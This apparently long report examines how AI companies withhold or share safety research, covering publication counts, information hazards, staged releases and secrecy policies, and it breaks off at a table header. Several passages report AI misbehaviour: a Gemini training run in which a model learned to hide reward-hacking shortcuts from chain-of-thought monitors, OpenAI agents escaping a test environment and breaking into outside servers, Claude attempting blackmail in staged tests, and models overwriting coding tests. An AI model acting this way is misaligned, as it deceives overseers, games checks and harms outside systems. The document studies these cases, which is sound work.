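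The simulated researchers also report their results honestly and never make mistakes in the analysis. Real researchers do make mistakes, and outsiders can catch them only if they can see the work. Companies also have a commercial reason to present their own AI models as safe. Rosenstock and colleagues cite a model by Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner in which some members try to win the others over to a favoured view regardless of the evidence. Well-connected groups did better in that model, presumably because each person had more honest results to weigh against the biased ones. The situation of AI companies is closer to this model than to a ring of impartial scientists.

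A field can keep several approaches going without hiding anything. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many mechanisms help groups solve problems by preserving a variety of solutions for a time. Sparse networks are one, and people's reluctance to change their minds is another. Funders could also pay several groups to pursue rival methods for a fixed period, even if one looks better early on.

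When independence does require silence, a short silence is usually enough. Two teams could test the same model separately and write down their conclusions before reading each other's reports. They could not steer each other towards their own suspicions, but could still check each other's work. Bernstein and colleagues' results suggest that alternating between separate work and contact can be better than constant contact, although it may not work as well for teams that keep building on their earlier results, because of the effect of storage.

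### Shared models and shared mistakes

Secrecy also does not guarantee that companies think differently. Their researchers have read the same papers, have often worked for the same employers, and start from the same basic methods, including RLHF, so two companies can hide their safety work from each other and still make the same mistake.

The cost of a common weakness can be large. Suppose three companies each test for a certain fault, and each test misses it 20% of the time. If the misses are unrelated, the chance that all three tests miss the fault is

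$$0.2^3 = 0.8\%$$

If all three use the same test and it fails in the same way each time, the chance that all three miss is 20%. If they use different tests, but a shared weakness causes half of each test's misses and the rest are unrelated, the chance is still about 10%. A second and third test with this weakness therefore add much less protection than they seem to.

Language models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two unrelated wrong guesses would match only a third of the time. The more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

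This matters for alignment because researchers use language models to grade other models' answers and to monitor them for bad behaviour. If a company checks its model with a rival's model, the two may share many of the same blind spots, making the check less independent than the company expects. Some of the agreement may come from flawed or ambiguous test questions, so the 60% figure does not directly measure how often a monitoring model would miss a real danger.

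More secrecy would not stop companies from relying on the same models and tests, and it could make the overlap harder to notice. If companies publish which models and tests they use, an evaluator can choose different ones. If they don't, three companies may each count the same test as an extra layer of protection without knowing that the other two use it.

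## How much AI safety research stays inside companies, and why?

Nobody outside the leading AI companies knows how much of their safety research they keep to themselves. Current or former staff at each of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind say some of it stays unpublished, for reasons ranging from lack of time to fear of helping a competitor. The companies also publish a great deal, including some findings that make them look bad.

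### Why nobody can calculate the share

If a company publishes $P$ safety results and keeps $U$ to itself, then

$$\text{unpublished share} = \frac{U}{P+U}$$

Outsiders can count the results that companies publish ($P$) but not the ones they withhold ($U$). *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) found 80 papers on safe AI development that the three companies published between January 2022 and July 2024. If the companies held back another 20 results of the same kind, they withheld 20% of their results, and if they held back 240, they withheld 75%. The 80 papers are consistent with either figure, and Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that missing the unpublished work may be a significant limitation.

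Even the published work is hard to count. Delaney and colleagues had to correct their first version because faulty code had left out relevant papers. Strauss and colleagues noticed that their own data seemed to lack the main InstructGPT paper, which has about 13,000 citations. Researchers also disagree about what to count. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) took everything listed on the companies' own research pages, while Strauss and colleagues searched a database of papers and gave each company credit for its share of the authors. These are their totals for research of all kinds, not only safety:

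| Count | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strauss and colleagues, 2020 to March 2025 | 64 | 62 | 969 |
| *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, to the end of 2025 | 59 | 86 | 233 |

The totals for Google DeepMind differ so much partly because Strauss and colleagues included the rest of Google, and partly because DeepMind's own list starts only in 2023.

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used a language model to judge from each work's title whether it was about safety. By this measure, safety's share of the output fell at Anthropic, rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at DeepMind. The drop doesn't mean that Anthropic became more secretive about safety, because its product teams may have posted more.

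Changes in the number of papers are a little more informative. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that AI research became less public between 2023 and 2024, with an especially steep fall in papers at Google DeepMind. They suggest that DeepMind may have held papers back for competitive reasons, but also that it was changing from a pure research laboratory into the developer of Google's Gemini models. Researchers who work on a product write fewer papers, so secrecy may not explain the whole fall.

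Selective publication can also give outsiders a false picture of what companies work on. In Delaney and colleagues' count, 24% of the papers were about interpretability, which is fairly harmless to publish. Another 13% were about robustness, which includes work that could teach attackers how to defeat a safeguard. If companies withhold more of their robustness work, they will look less interested in it than they are. The count included no papers on controlling models that may be misaligned, but companies may have been working on the problem without publishing. A charity that funded work to fill this gap might pay for a result that a company already had.

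### What the companies and their staff say

The most detailed reports are about Google DeepMind. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had introduced stricter vetting and more bureaucracy for research papers. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) notes that the newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists. The new rules included a six-month embargo on certain papers and a requirement for several approvals, according to *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). The rules covered AI research in general, so they don't show how many safety papers DeepMind delayed.

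Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that, according to some scientists, DeepMind held back work showing that Google's models performed worse than others, as well as work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. The second claim is surprising, because a company that only wanted to beat OpenAI would have published that work. DeepMind may have wanted to avoid provoking OpenAI into publishing weaknesses in Google's models.

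Nicholas Carlini, who studies how attackers can defeat machine-learning systems, had left DeepMind for Anthropic a month earlier. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) wrote that getting papers approved had become considerably harder, and that he had published only by pushing ahead regardless of the rules. He blamed DeepMind's leadership, not his colleagues, and kept the details of his complaints private. His case suggests that a company's publication list can hide a restrictive policy, because outsiders never see the papers of researchers who gave up on publishing.

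OpenAI predicted in its 2018 charter that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less, but that sharing safety research would become more important. Its former staff give mixed accounts of what happened. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who had recently left, wrote in July 2025 that much of the company's safety work was unpublished. That year a former policy researcher said anonymously that the approval process had kept gaining steps and was hardest on papers that presented a problem without a solution. Another former employee said that OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling much more capable AI systems until the company disbanded it, had mostly been free to publish.

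Two senior Anthropic researchers, in nearly identical anonymous accounts from 2023 and 2025, said that staff are generally free to publish safety work but decide case by case, weighing a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it, the commercial cost and any danger. Carlini heard much the same in more than twenty hours of conversations before he joined. He understood that Anthropic keeps its work on better models and products private but publishes safety research, because safety "shouldn't be a competitive advantage". But he had not yet worked there, and he admitted he had received some special treatment.

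These accounts come from a handful of people. Researchers who leave because of a company's rules have more reason to talk about them than those who are content, and current employees may be loyal to their employer. But the accounts agree that much depends on the judgement of people inside each company, which outsiders cannot check.

The clearest change by 2026 was in the safety documents that companies release with their models. At an international summit in 2024, Google and other companies promised to report publicly on their models' capabilities and risks. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) reports that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, its version of a system card, and published a six-page one three weeks later. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is several times that length and has sections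 on outside testing and on whether the model deliberately underperforms in tests. But a report on one finished model doesn't have to include the safety methods that a company tried and abandoned.

### Why a result stays unpublished

Safety research often stays inside companies for mundane reasons. Writing a paper can take weeks that a researcher would rather spend on the next experiment, and many results seem too minor to justify the effort. DeepMind's safety researchers have explained that much of the company's practical safety work consists of putting known techniques into products, which leaves little to write a paper about. Outsiders can still miss out on useful information. If a team spends a month on an idea that fails and tells nobody, another team may spend a month on the same idea.

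Trade secrets are a more deliberate reason. Publishing a method like RLHF, which made models both safer and more useful, helps a company's competitors build better products. Companies still publish some commercially valuable work. In Delaney and colleagues' count, the largest group of papers, 31 of the 80, was about better ways to train models with human feedback. Companies may withhold even more of this work than they publish.

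AI companies gain most commercially from keeping safety research secret when customers would notice the difference it makes. A bank will pay for a model that is less likely to leak its clients' data. It has much less reason to pay for one that is slightly less likely to cause a global catastrophe, because it would suffer just as much if another company's model caused one. Companies should therefore gain little from withholding research that only reduces catastrophic risk. But many methods that reduce this risk also appeal to customers, which gives companies a reason to withhold them. For example, a way to stop AI agents from using computers without permission would appeal to a bank and might also prevent a catastrophe.

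Companies also worry about lawsuits. Strauss and colleagues argue that detailed records of how people use a model can reveal bias, privacy leaks or manipulation, and that keeping them private is a rational response to legal risk and competition. They found eight company papers on misinformation and 53 from universities, although universities had published only a little over twice as much generative AI research overall. The companies may have withheld such research or never done it. Fear of lawsuits could explain either, since a company that never studies a harm creates no research documents for a plaintiff to find.

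Publishing can damage a company's reputation too. In 2025 Anthropic reported that its model Claude had tried to blackmail people in staged tests, and that it sometimes tried to alert the authorities when a user seemed to be breaking the law. Many news stories treated this as a scandal about Claude, and some readers thought Anthropic had intended the behaviour, though the company had described it as concerning. A company that found the same fault in its own model and said nothing would have avoided those headlines.

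Some results are also dangerous to publish. This is the most respectable reason for withholding them, so a company has an incentive to give it even when its real concern is commercial, and outsiders can't easily tell which reason applies.

### What self-driving car companies do with crash data

Makers of self-driving cars show how far companies may go in treating safety as a competitive asset. For *My Precious Crash Data* (2025), Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues interviewed twelve employees who work with their companies' records of crashes and near-crashes. These records are valuable because dangerous situations are rare and strange, and a car's software handles them badly if it was trained on too few. If companies pooled their records, each could learn from the others' accidents.

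Companies that make automated vehicles share little beyond what the law requires, which is often only general facts such as the month of a crash, the manufacturer and whether anyone was hurt. New European rules require event recorders in highly automated vehicles, but the recorders don't capture the location, the time or the car's path in detail.

The interviews revealed two obstacles that earlier research had missed. First, a company spends a lot of money selecting and preparing crash records, and these records reveal how its machine-learning systems work and how it improves them. Even teams within one company argue over access. Second, the employees saw safety knowledge as private property that gave their company an edge, rather than as something that belongs to the public. Sandhaus and colleagues conclude that the main problem is a lack of incentive, which better data-sharing software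 would not fix by itself. They suggest that companies could contribute dangerous road situations to a shared simulator without revealing how their own cars handle them.

Twelve interviews can show that these attitudes exist, but not how common they are. AI companies also publish far more about safety than carmakers seem to, so the comparison fits their papers poorly. It fits their user logs, incident reports and training data much better, because these, like crash records, are expensive to collect and reveal how the product works.

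### A mistake that Google published

Many AI models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this text, known as the chain of thought, for signs of misbehaviour. One example is reward hacking, in which a model takes shortcuts to earn reward without doing the task as intended. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), which Google published in October 2026, describes one of the company's training runs that was supposed to penalise a model for taking such shortcuts but accidentally applied the penalty to its written reasoning as well. The model could then avoid part of the penalty by not mentioning a shortcut it was taking.

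To estimate what such a penalty does, Google analysed a small training run that was not part of any product. A forum user quotes the figures from Google's full report in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026). Over the course of training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run where the penalty was not based on the reasoning, the model mentioned its shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start.

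If the 26% increase applies to the shortcuts themselves, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number of silent ones rose from about 11 to

$$126 \times 0.364 \approx 46$$

A developer who only counted suspicious words would have thought that the model was improving.

This admission is evidence against the idea that companies hide whatever embarrasses them. But it was fairly easy for Google to make, because the figures came from that small run, not from a product, and they supported Google's policy of not penalising what models write in their reasoning. Figures showing that a model already on sale had learned to hide its shortcuts would have been much more damaging to Google.

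AI companies already knew about the general danger. In March 2025, OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* showed that a model under too much pressure to produce innocent-looking reasoning learns to hide its intentions and continues to cheat. Four months later, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) called the ability to monitor such reasoning a fragile opportunity. Its coauthors included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. One of them, Anca Dragan, later helped write Google's account of its error.

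A published warning does not prevent an accident. Any developer that trains models in this way could make the same error just by applying a penalty to the wrong text. A description of how the error happened is more useful to other companies than another general warning, because they can check their own training for the same fault. If a second company repeated an error that the first had found but not disclosed, that would be direct evidence that secrecy makes AI less safe.

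### The dismissals at OpenAI

Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who led the writing of the 2025 warning, later joined OpenAI. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired them along with Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on its safety team. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of a July incident in which its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to examine the incident independently, and Korbak was the technical contact for that review.

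OpenAI, which fired three safety researchers, said that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

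The three former employees published a joint letter on 8 October, and each gave a separate account on social media. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that OpenAI told Korbak verbally that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Wang said OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. She had been helping with recruitment, and she said the company gave her the access for that work and never acted on her request to remove it. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. The letter said he had removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believed OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The three also denied leaking to the press concerns about the monitoring of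 OpenAI's Astra model.

By 9 October OpenAI had not disclosed its specific reasons. A few days earlier, Nolan (2026) wrote in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that it was unclear what information the three had allegedly shared, or with whom. Bloomberg had reported that some of it concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. A company has good reason to protect such information, since it could help someone break in, but an evaluator investigating how agents escaped from a test environment might need it.

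Both sides could be partly right. An employee can break a rule about information while doing valuable safety work, and an employer can enforce that rule against a troublesome employee when it would overlook the same breach by someone else. Documents could settle some of the claims. For example, if Wang asked the IT department to remove her access, there should be a record of the request.

The law probably offers the three little protection. Charlie Bullock, a policy specialist at LawAI, wrote in a social media post quoted by Nolan that California protects whistleblowers who go to the government or raise concerns inside their company. It does not protect those who go to the press or to a private organisation, and Bullock thinks it probably shouldn't. Employees who want to discuss a worrying result with an outside evaluator therefore depend on their employer's permission.

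The letter warned that the firings were making other employees afraid to speak. The people who wrote it have a stake in that claim, but it is plausible. When staff don't know what their colleagues did wrong, cautious ones may share less than the rules allow. That would matter even if OpenAI had good grounds for all three dismissals, because safety researchers exchange much of what they know in conversations and private drafts.

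### Late warnings about incidents

A company can also take too long to tell people what its AI has done to them. Nolan describes how OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki site. The company reportedly knew about the hijacking for months but said nothing publicly until independent researchers revealed it. Others in the industry heavily criticised OpenAI for this and other delays in disclosing incidents.

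Around the time of the firings, OpenAI announced that it had alerted more than 100 organisations to "misaligned agent activity". In one case, its agents had targeted the Australian government for the second time. According to Nolan, the company has conceded that it needs clearer standards for disclosing such incidents.

Most of the reasons for not publishing research don't apply to a private warning. A warning takes little effort and doesn't have to reveal a trade secret or teach attackers anything. A company may need time to detect a breach and find out what happened. After that, a delay mostly protects the company from lawsuits and bad publicity, and it leaves the people running the affected system without the information they need to check their records and fix the vulnerability.

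## When is an alignment result too dangerous to publish?

An alignment result is too dangerous to publish if publishing it would do more to help people cause harm than to help others prevent it. That depends mostly on how many people would have discovered the result anyway, and on whether anyone can fix the problem it reveals. OpenAI and two smaller organisations have tried withholding AI research for safety reasons, but there is little public evidence that this prevented any harm.

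### How true information can do harm

In *Information Hazards*, Nick Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and could cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He calls the genetic sequence of a deadly virus a data hazard. An idea hazard is a general idea that is dangerous even without such detail, because a well-prepared reader can work out the rest. Drawing attention to information that is already public can create an attention hazard. Someone who wants to do damage has many methods to choose from, and an expert who discusses the most dangerous one shortens the search. Secrecy can also attract attention, as the American physicists' silence about fission did.

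Some alignment results also make AI models more capable, as RLHF did. Bostrom calls the risk from this kind of progress a development hazard, and it exists even if nobody intends harm. *2018 Update*, a strategy document from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses two comparisons to show why such results are hard to recognise in advance. Interval arithmetic calculates with upper and lower limits, so the square root of a number between 4 and 9 comes out as "between 2 and 3". It tells people how far to trust a calculation but doesn't make the calculation faster. An alignment result like that would be safe to share. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a photograph by itself, but the people who developed machine learning relied on it. Researchers may need years to find out which example their result resembles.

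Keeping such a result secret may only postpone the problem. Bostrom points out that a country with a comfortable military lead can make itself less safe by inventing the next weapon early, because the secret eventually leaks and its rivals then have the weapon too. A company worried about where a line of research leads may do better not to pursue it.

A result that reveals a weakness in a model's safeguards creates an enemy hazard, in which information makes an opponent stronger. The company needs to know about the weakness, but so does anyone trying to get past the safeguards. The danger of publishing depends largely on the level of detail, because reporting how often a safeguard failed in tests helps an attacker much less than giving working instructions for bypassing it.

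Alignment papers can also affect AI models directly, because developers train models on text from the internet. Bostrom uses the term "information system hazard" for the risk that some input makes a computer system behave badly. He was thinking mainly of things like viruses and hacking, but the definition also covers a paper that teaches a future model how its developers test it, even if the paper is harmless to human readers.

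Bostrom thinks the best response to an information hazard is often to do nothing rather than restrict the information. More information is sometimes safer than less, he argues, because people can draw harmful conclusions from part of the truth. He also warns that restrictions on information have often served special interests, so outsiders have reason to be sceptical when insiders say their work must stay hidden.

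### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose that ten research groups have the same harmful result, and that each decides for itself whether to publish. All ten want what is best for everyone, but each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging the release to be safe. If $p$ is that chance and $n$ is the number of groups, the chance that at least one of them publishes is

$$1-(1-p)^n = 1-0.9^{10} \approx 65\%$$

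Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). In their model, each person's estimate of an action's value is the true value plus a random error. The group's average estimate may be quite accurate, but the most optimistic member decides what happens. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team had this power in 1939, when its refusal was enough to end Leo Szilard's plan to keep fission research secret.

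The formula assumes that the groups make their mistakes independently. If they always made the same mistake, the chance of publication would stay at 10% however many groups there were. With three independent groups instead of ten, the chance of publication falls to 27%.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. The groups can discuss the decision first, although that may mean sharing the dangerous result. If they can't talk, each can demand stronger evidence than it would if deciding alone, since a group that favours publishing may be the one that has made the mistake. They can also vote. In the example, a majority would approve the release only if at least six of the ten groups were wrong, and the chance of that is about 1 in 7,000 if their mistakes are independent.

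Requiring every group to agree to publication creates the opposite problem. If a result is safe and useful, but each of ten groups has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it is dangerous, there is a 65% chance that at least one will veto it.

History offers some support for acting alone. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to Bostrom and colleagues, emphasizes their admission that their advice might not have improved the past. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, though most of his colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people may remember the successes of such rebels better than their failures, and that people in the past may have been too obedient, so the curse partly made up for it.

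That second point matters for AI companies, whose employees already risk their jobs if they share too much. A company with strict approval rules may suppress good results more often than it releases bad ones. But a company that holds a paper back can still publish it next year, and it can't take the paper back once people have read it. So there is a case for asking a few colleagues elsewhere before releasing something that might be dangerous.

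### Would misusers find it anyway, and can defenders act?

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) proposes deciding whether to publish a result by comparing how much publication would help attackers and defenders. Attackers gain most if they have the skill to use the result but would not have discovered it themselves, and little otherwise. Defenders gain if they didn't already know about the problem, if a good solution exists, and if they can get people to adopt it without too much expense or effort.

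Shevlane and Dafoe reject researchers' common argument that publishing does no harm because another group will soon publish the same thing, since every group could make it. They want researchers to ask instead what decision they would want the whole field to make.

Software flaws usually pass the test. New ones turn up constantly, and attackers can often find them without help. A software maker that knows about a flaw can often write a complete fix within weeks and send it to users automatically. Security researchers therefore tend to warn the maker privately, wait a while and then publish.

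Knowledge of how to make a dangerous virus is different, because fewer attackers could discover it on their own and defenders may have no good response. There was still no vaccine against HIV when Shevlane and Dafoe wrote, and protection against a virus can't be sent over the internet like a software patch. Locks are a similar case. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, because the only complete remedy was to replace the locks with a system that had no master key.

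To apply the test to alignment, suppose that researchers find a general weakness in how several companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests. Imagine that 100 people would exploit it if they knew about it, and that 20 of them already do. If someone tells the companies, they can fix the weakness in a month. Otherwise it takes them a year to notice. A rough measure of the danger is the number of people who know about the weakness multiplied by the number of months they can use it:

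| What the researchers do | Companies can fix it in a month | Nobody can fix it for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Publish at once | 100 × 1 = 100 | 100 × 12 = 1,200 |
| Tell nobody | 20 × 12 = 240 | 20 × 12 = 240 |
| Tell the companies, then publish after a month | 20 × 1 = 20 | 20 × 1 + 100 × 11 = 1,120 |

The middle column describes models that run on a company's own servers, where one change protects every user. A private warning followed by publication is clearly best there, and even immediate publication is better than silence. The right-hand column describes models that people have already downloaded, which nobody can recall. The researchers should still warn the developers, who can protect their next models, but they should hold back the details for longer.

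The answer also depends on how many people would find the weakness without help. If 90 of the 100 already knew about it, a year of silence would reduce the danger only from 1,200 to 1,080. By making discoveries easier, AI may lead more people to find such weaknesses independently, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's separate findings in cryptography suggest.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication will increase misuse in a significant share of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. AI misuse tends to exploit social habits, which are harder to change than software. In one case they mention, criminals used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone, exploiting people's trust in familiar voices. A world without that trust would be worse in other ways. Their test leaves out the other benefits of publishing, such as scientific progress and public oversight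 of laboratories, so a result can fail it and still be worth releasing.

When an alignment result also raises capabilities, the main danger may be a careless developer rather than an attacker. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that the same questions still apply, but the defence is to fix the technology. Researchers who find a more powerful training method with a dangerous side effect could delay publishing until they know how to prevent the side effect.

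### What rivals do when they know how close they are

A company's publications also show its rivals how capable its models are, which can affect how carefully those rivals work. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) study this with a mathematical model in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) presented an earlier version as *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

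Two states race to build a powerful technology. Each has a research capability $x$, which it can't change, and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1. Safety slows it down, so its performance is $k = x - s$. State 1 wins with probability

$$P(\text{1 wins}) = \frac{e^{mk_1}}{e^{mk_1}+e^{mk_2}}$$

where $m$ measures how decisive a lead is. With $m = 1$, a lead of 0.1 in performance gives a 52% chance of winning, so luck matters far more than effort. With $m = 50$, the same lead gives a 99% chance.

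The winner then uses the technology. It works with probability $s$, and otherwise causes a disaster that leaves both states with a payoff of 0. If it works, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets $1-\eta$, where $\eta$ (eta) measures the hostility between them.

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare three situations. The states may know neither capability, even their own, or each may know only its own, or both may know both. Public knowledge has two opposite effects. States that are far apart can relax, because the one behind has little hope of catching up and the leader can afford to be careful. States that are close together cut corners, since a small gain could decide the race. In the extreme case where the better performer always wins, the leader's safety level is

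$$s = \frac{\text{lead in capability}}{\eta}$$

up to a maximum of 1. With $\eta = 0.9$, a lead of 0.9 makes the leader perfectly safe, while a lead of 0.09 reduces its safety to 0.1 and makes a disaster 90% likely.

Which effect is stronger depends on how decisive the race is. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when $m$ is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is above. States that know nothing, even about themselves, are never in more danger than those with private knowledge, because they can't tell whether cutting corners would help them. This is little help to an AI company, which can hardly avoid learning how good its own models are. Risk also rises if the loser's work can cause a disaster, because each side then benefits less from its own caution.

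The historical evidence is thin. The researchers illustrate each combination of knowledge and distance with one case, such as the American rush to launch a satellite after Sputnik showed that the Soviet Union was ahead, and they chose the cases knowing what the model predicts. In a plain-language summary, they warn readers not to rely too heavily on any one model, including theirs. They add that leading AI companies had regularly published capability results while still investing in safety, which suggested that the race was not yet very decisive. They wrote the summary before ChatGPT made the competition much more intense.

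The model covers only knowledge of how capable a rival is, but a paper that explains a method could also make the rival more capable. The model is therefore more useful for deciding whether to announce test scores than whether to publish an alignment technique.

### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually convincing text. The lab released a small version but held back the larger ones because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake news and fake product reviews. It called this staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure", borrowing the term "responsible disclosure" from computer security.

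Shevlane and Dafoe recount that the critics also borrowed arguments from computer security. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that withholding the model was futile. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, pointed out that security researchers often delay publication by only about a month. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, first objected that such models were not dangerous. When his team published its own, he said that they were dangerous and that researchers needed access to guard against them.

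Part of that defence was the hope that software could recognise text written by AI. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that generated fake news, partly for this purpose. But when the team filtered out the articles its detector recognised, the rest were harder to detect. An attacker with a copy of the detector could filter articles the same way.

OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 during 2019 and the full model that November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This could mean that the fear was exaggerated, that the delay gave people time to prepare, or that nobody noticed the misuse. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people had tried to misuse its next model, GPT-3, in ways it had not anticipated or had not expected to be so common, including spam for dubious medical products. OpenAI had kept GPT-3 on its own servers, where it could see such attempts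 and stop them. It could not have done this if it had released the model for download, even in stages.

### MIRI's closed research

MIRI went much further in 2018, when it decided to keep most of its new results private unless it had a specific reason to release them. It was looking for a theory of how to build AI systems that pursue the goals people give them, and it feared that such a theory would also help others build more powerful systems.

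MIRI also thought that secrecy would speed up the work. Its researchers reported holding back from promising ideas when they had not yet considered whether those ideas were safe to share, and thinking more freely in meetings where everyone had agreed to share nothing. Explaining half-finished ideas to outsiders took time and seemed to do little good. MIRI expected lost feedback, weaker recruitment and more difficult fundraising to be substantial drawbacks, but predicted that its research would go faster overall.

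Two years later, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reported that the main project had "largely failed". Nate Soares, its executive director, was unsure whether the researchers had done the work badly, the problem was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong. Some staff left, and others tried to rescue parts of the work. MIRI later turned from technical research towards policy and public persuasion.

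Critics can reasonably argue that outside readers might have answered Soares's question, or answered it sooner, if, for example, a mathematician elsewhere had spotted a flaw in the theory in its first year. Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a group has dangerous discoveries or nothing worth publishing. During MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, one commenter asked for a list of its recent work and spending, and argued that withholding most of its research was a poor way to seek money from the public. An employee replied that fear of dangerous leaks was not the reason MIRI published no complete list. Speaking personally, the employee called the failed research push "absolutely the right bet" but said it had produced essentially nothing.

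This doesn't show that secrecy caused the failure. The project was very ambitious, and most such projects fail whether or not they are public. MIRI had also found that few outsiders understood or used its earlier, published work, so secrecy may have cut it off from less outside criticism than a more conventional group would have lost. The clearer loss is to other researchers, who may repeat the failed work.

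### Conjecture's rules for keeping secrets

Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) sets out a more detailed system. Conjecture, an alignment company in London, wanted to stop its employees from accidentally helping others build powerful AI sooner. The policy explicitly excludes information that would merely embarrass the company.

The company classifies every project as secret, private or public. Only people on a written list may know about a secret project. Private projects may be shared with named groups, which can include other organisations. The chief executive has access to everything and settles disputes. Any new project that could conceivably make AI more capable starts out secret. Employees may not even reveal that the company uses a published technique for faster training, since that would draw attention to the technique.

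Conjecture justifies the short lists with some arithmetic. If each of 30 employees has a 95% chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all of them do is

$$0.95^{30} \approx 21\%$$

For a list of five people, it is 77%. The calculation is the same as for the unilateralist's curse, except that it concerns carelessness rather than bad judgement.

A private project can become public only if all its members and a strong majority of trusted outsiders agree. This protects against one overconfident employee, and consulting outsiders provides some of the correction that MIRI lacked. But each member has a veto, so the company will probably also hold back some useful results. The policy also gives one executive a great deal of power, including over whether a leak was deliberate and the employee must leave.

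Conjecture promised to review the policy every quarter. In 2023 it moved to a new research programme on AI systems that reason in ways people can follow. That change is little evidence of whether the rules worked, and outsiders can't judge that without knowing what the company kept secret.

### Research papers as training data

Since 2025, alignment researchers have debated whether to keep some of their work out of models' training data. One worry is that a model that has read about a safety test may recognise it and behave well only during the test. Another is that a model may learn to act like the deceptive AI systems it has read about. Bostrom described something similar in people, who can copy a bad role model without noticing, and called it a template hazard.

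Some evidence supports the second worry. In early 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a model on invented documents that said Claude often cheats to earn reward. The documents contained no examples of cheating, but the model became more inclined to flatter users and occasionally tried to overwrite the tests in coding tasks. Documents that said the opposite had the opposite effect. Ordinary safety training later removed the most serious behaviour. That May, Anthropic reported that an early version of Claude Opus 4 had picked up details from the published transcripts of an alignment experiment and sometimes responded as if it were in the experiment's fictional scenario.

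In January 2026 Cameron Tice and colleagues reported a larger test that trained fairly small models from scratch. Extra documents about AI systems behaving badly made the models choose harmful actions more often. Extra documents about AI systems behaving well reduced such choices from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but did not eliminate them. Much larger models might respond differently, and the test measured answers to written questions rather than actions.

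Authors can ask developers to leave a document out of training data by including a canary string, a unique series of characters that software can search for. People can still read and criticise the paper, so this hinders research far less than secrecy does. But it works only if developers look for the string, and news stories and forum posts about the paper usually won't contain it. A model that can search the web may also find the paper while working on a task. Companies also increasingly want models to help with alignment research, which is harder for a model trained without any.

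Tice and colleagues' results suggest that adding good examples to training data may do more than removing bad ones. Adding good examples might stop a model from imitating the villains in its training data, but it would not stop the model from learning how a particular test works. The case for filtering is therefore strongest for details of tests and monitoring systems that developers still use, and much weaker for general discussion of how AI could go wrong.

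## How can rival developers share safety findings?

Rival AI developers already share safety findings in several ways without publishing them. These arrangements protect secrets well, but each company can usually withhold whatever it likes. Nuclear operators, airlines and genome scientists have shared more. Nuclear operators had to pay for each other's accidents, the law protected pilots who reported mistakes, and genome scientists' funders insisted on openness. AI developers have only weak versions of these incentives.

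| Arrangement | Who sees the findings | Who decides what to share | What it protects |
|---|---|---|---|
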